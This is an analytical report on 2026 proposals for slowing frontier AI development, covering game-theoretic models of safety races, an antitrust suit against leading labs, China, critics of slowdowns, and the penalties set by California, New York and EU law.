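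OpenAI has started publishing its own perplexity figures, which could help rivals judge how fast it is moving. But outsiders cannot check the figures, because OpenAI calculates them on its own internal code. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had outlined the idea a week earlier, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore pass a threshold in practice without its perplexity showing it.

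The essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, NDTV Profit reported. Three years earlier, OpenAI's leaders had been more specific about enforcement. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a collective limit on how much AI capability could grow each year, backed by an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits.

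| Proposal | Who would check | Consequence of a breach | Shared timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | To be developed | None yet | None yet |
| Amodei's three steps | Embedded evaluators | Not specified | Governments and industry would set the pace |
| White House Accord | External auditor | None in law | None |
| Amodei's five principles | Evaluators and licensed testers | Regulators could block training, internal use or release | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and capability thresholds |
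| OpenAI's limits | Not specified | Not specified | Capability thresholds |

Amodei's five principles come closest to supplying everything a conditional promise needs, but only if a legislature adopts them.

### When penalties and rewards work

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) tests penalties and rewards in an evolutionary model, where developers tend to imitate whichever strategy earns most. Two developers race through W steps to win a prize B. A safe developer moves one step per round and an unsafe one moves s steps. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability p.

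Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and share the prize, so each earns B/2W per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. If the prize is much larger than any income earned along the way, both do better being safe when

(1 − p)s < 1.

If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), all developers would earn more by being safe when the probability that unsafe work ends in disaster (p) is above 33%. But an unsafe developer that competes with a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour tends to spread only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers drift towards unsafe work even though they all earn less that way.

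When a small lead decides the race, copying a rival's last move does not solve the problem. After one unsafe round, the rival is half a step ahead. If the copier then switches to unsafe work too, both move at the same speed and the rival still wins. An agreement enforced only by the threat to resume racing has the same weakness.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers in their model punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, though this also slows the punisher. A punishment that cuts both developers' speed by one step per round stops the safe developer and leaves the unsafe one at a third of its former speed. In a race of 100 steps, it lets punishers displace unsafe developers at a risk level of about 60%, down from 78%. A punishment strong enough to stop both developers lowers that level to 33%, so punishment can work even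 when it brings the punisher to a halt.

Taking away the income an unsafe developer earns in a round does not change the results, because speed wins the prize. This supports giving regulators the power to stop a training run, since a company might treat a fine as one more cost of winning.

Penalties can backfire when the risk is low. If p is below 33%, fast and unsafe work is better for all the developers, but effective penalties can still suppress it if they set the punisher back only slightly. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards, such as sharing knowledge or staff with a safe rival, avoid this problem but usually reduce unsafe work less. Giving rewards also sets a developer back, so safe developers that accept help without giving any do better. They recommend rewards when the size of the risk is unknown and penalties when the risk is clearly high.

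The model's warning about over-regulation depends on its assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Under that assumption, a 30% chance of losing everything can be worth accepting to move one and a half times as fast. If the disaster also harmed rivals and the public, penalties would be justified at much lower levels of risk.

Han and three co-authors studied binding agreements in a 2022 article, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers could choose whether to promise safe conduct, and only those that broke a promise faced a penalty. This arrangement produced good outcomes at both high and low risk, because developers could decline to promise when speed was better for everyone. The penalty was essential, but the voluntary commitments of 2026 mostly lack one.

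Regulators may not need to influence every company if a few have far more connections than the rest. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find much less unsafe development in such networks, where making the few well-connected companies safe can change the behaviour of the others. The effect nearly disappears when all companies have similar connections. That probably describes the handful of frontier developers better, since nearly all of them compete with one another.

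### Antitrust law

US antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a slowdown. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded favourably to Amodei.

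The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, and public replies to an essay may not be enough. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, Huamani reports, and do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to private, collective restraint, which would include a conditional promise between rivals.

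A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Joint safety standards are easier to defend than a joint limit on output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. For example, companies that register a research venture under one federal statute can avoid triple damages but can still lose a lawsuit.

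Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would allow certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need "an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Both may be right about different steps. A company can publish its test results or let evaluators in without anyone's permission, but agreeing with a rival on when to stop training carries much more legal risk.

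Hammond suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they act under a government-approved agreement. A law that imposed the same waiting period on everyone would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies could comply without making an agreement with each other.

### Rivals that do not sign

An agreement can be worth having even if one rival refuses to join. Suppose a third developer, C, enters the race between A and B and adds another two percentage points of risk. If all three continue, each has a one-third chance of winning and the risk is 10%, so each expects about 33 − 20 − 50 = −37. If A and B stop and C continues, the risk falls to 6% and A and B each expect −30, which is 7 better than if they had continued.

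Keeping the agreement is harder, because A could improve its result from −30 to −10 by going back to work. Even with perfect detection, the agreement needs a penalty of more than 20. It also depends on A and B lowering the risk by stopping. If the risk were 10% with only C racing, A and B would each get −50 by stopping, so they would do better to race.

A clause that releases everyone as soon as one company refuses would lose the gain in the first case. A law avoids this problem within one country because it binds C too. Amodei argues for mandatory rules, like those in aviation and medicine, because under self-regulation a single company that did not comply could endanger the public.

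### China and the length of a slowdown

American law cannot bind Chinese developers, so Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with measures to slow China down, including three export-control bills and limits on remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Lifland thinks this provides far too little time. ChinaTalk estimates that the true American lead is roughly nine months. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research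 as slowly as possible without losing.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. The two disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. The American lead is long enough to allow a few extra months of research, but if the work needs ten years, a domestic slowdown can only be a first step toward an international one.

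The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty proposal, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research while keeping today's safe applications available. Verification is central because the parties do not trust each other. The two governments have taken a much smaller step by arranging a channel for reporting AI incidents.

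China may also doubt that an American offer is sincere. According to Tom's Hardware, the state newspaper China Daily described Amodei's plan as a club with rules "drafted before the guest list is announced". Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to chips. The restrictions could weaken China's position and push it to negotiate, but they also give it reason to see the safety argument as a way to keep it behind.

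### The case against slowing down

Trump rejected the September calls and described the idea of AI destroying humanity as "a HOAX". On that view, the loss from a catastrophe in the worked example is close to zero, so both developers are right to race and an agreement would only waste money. His administration has also presented regulation as a way for the United States to lose the AI race, according to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025). This argument could persuade even someone who thinks the danger is real, if they expect China to keep racing.

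Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026 that constant warnings of doom discourage the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. He also said that executives who ask for regulation have a conflict of interest. Huang has one too, because a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives some support to his point about investment, but only if few firms are competing.

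### Whether leading companies want rules that protect them

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accuses Amodei of proposing rules that only companies with "armies of lawyers" could afford. He argues that the established laboratories would then write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also says Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut a model down.

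Limiting the rules to frontier companies would exempt small start-ups, but a newcomer close to the frontier would face the full cost of evaluators and audits with less revenue to pay for them. The clear procedure Amodei demands would limit officials' discretion, though Lifland thinks some contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is so weak.

Brennan and colleagues fear that companies will support rules that are too weak. In 2025 they warned that the industry could write a federal law that set basic transparency requirements and prevented states from going further. As a precedent, they cite a facial-recognition law that Microsoft supported in Washington state. That law made audits optional, while many campaigners had wanted to ban police use of the technology.

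The details of Amodei's November proposal count against this second charge. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says companies that obey it should still be open to lawsuits for negligence. A company mainly seeking protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. Others think he asks for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

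### What the law already requires

In August 2026, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg and asked them to pause AI development, quoting their companies' safety frameworks. He cited OpenAI's and Meta's promises to halt at a critical threshold, and the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reprints, Sanders threatens Senate action but does not name a law that required the companies to stop.

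Some laws do now attach consequences to a developer's framework. Their main provisions are as follows.

| Law | In force | What it requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large frontier developers must publish a framework, follow it, and justify material changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar duties, with serious safety incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
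| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has taken up the same approach as California in SB 315.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in enough revenue to cover a $1 million fine about every eight minutes. At that rate, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost it about $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue. Both fines are far below half the value of winning, the penalty needed in the worked example to keep a developer from racing alone.

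California's law makes breaking a published framework more expensive, but a company can still weaken its framework if it explains the change. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The more ambitious promises made by Anthropic and OpenAI remain outside the law. The risk of a fine for every broken promise also gives companies a reason to promise less.

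None of the American laws in the table requires a developer to stop at a capability threshold. The New York legislature voted to ban the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. European rules come closer. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable, though they write their own criteria for what is acceptable. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused, although the AI Act still applies to Meta.

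Congress has not passed a law like the one Amodei wants. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. This may improve the chances of a federal bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
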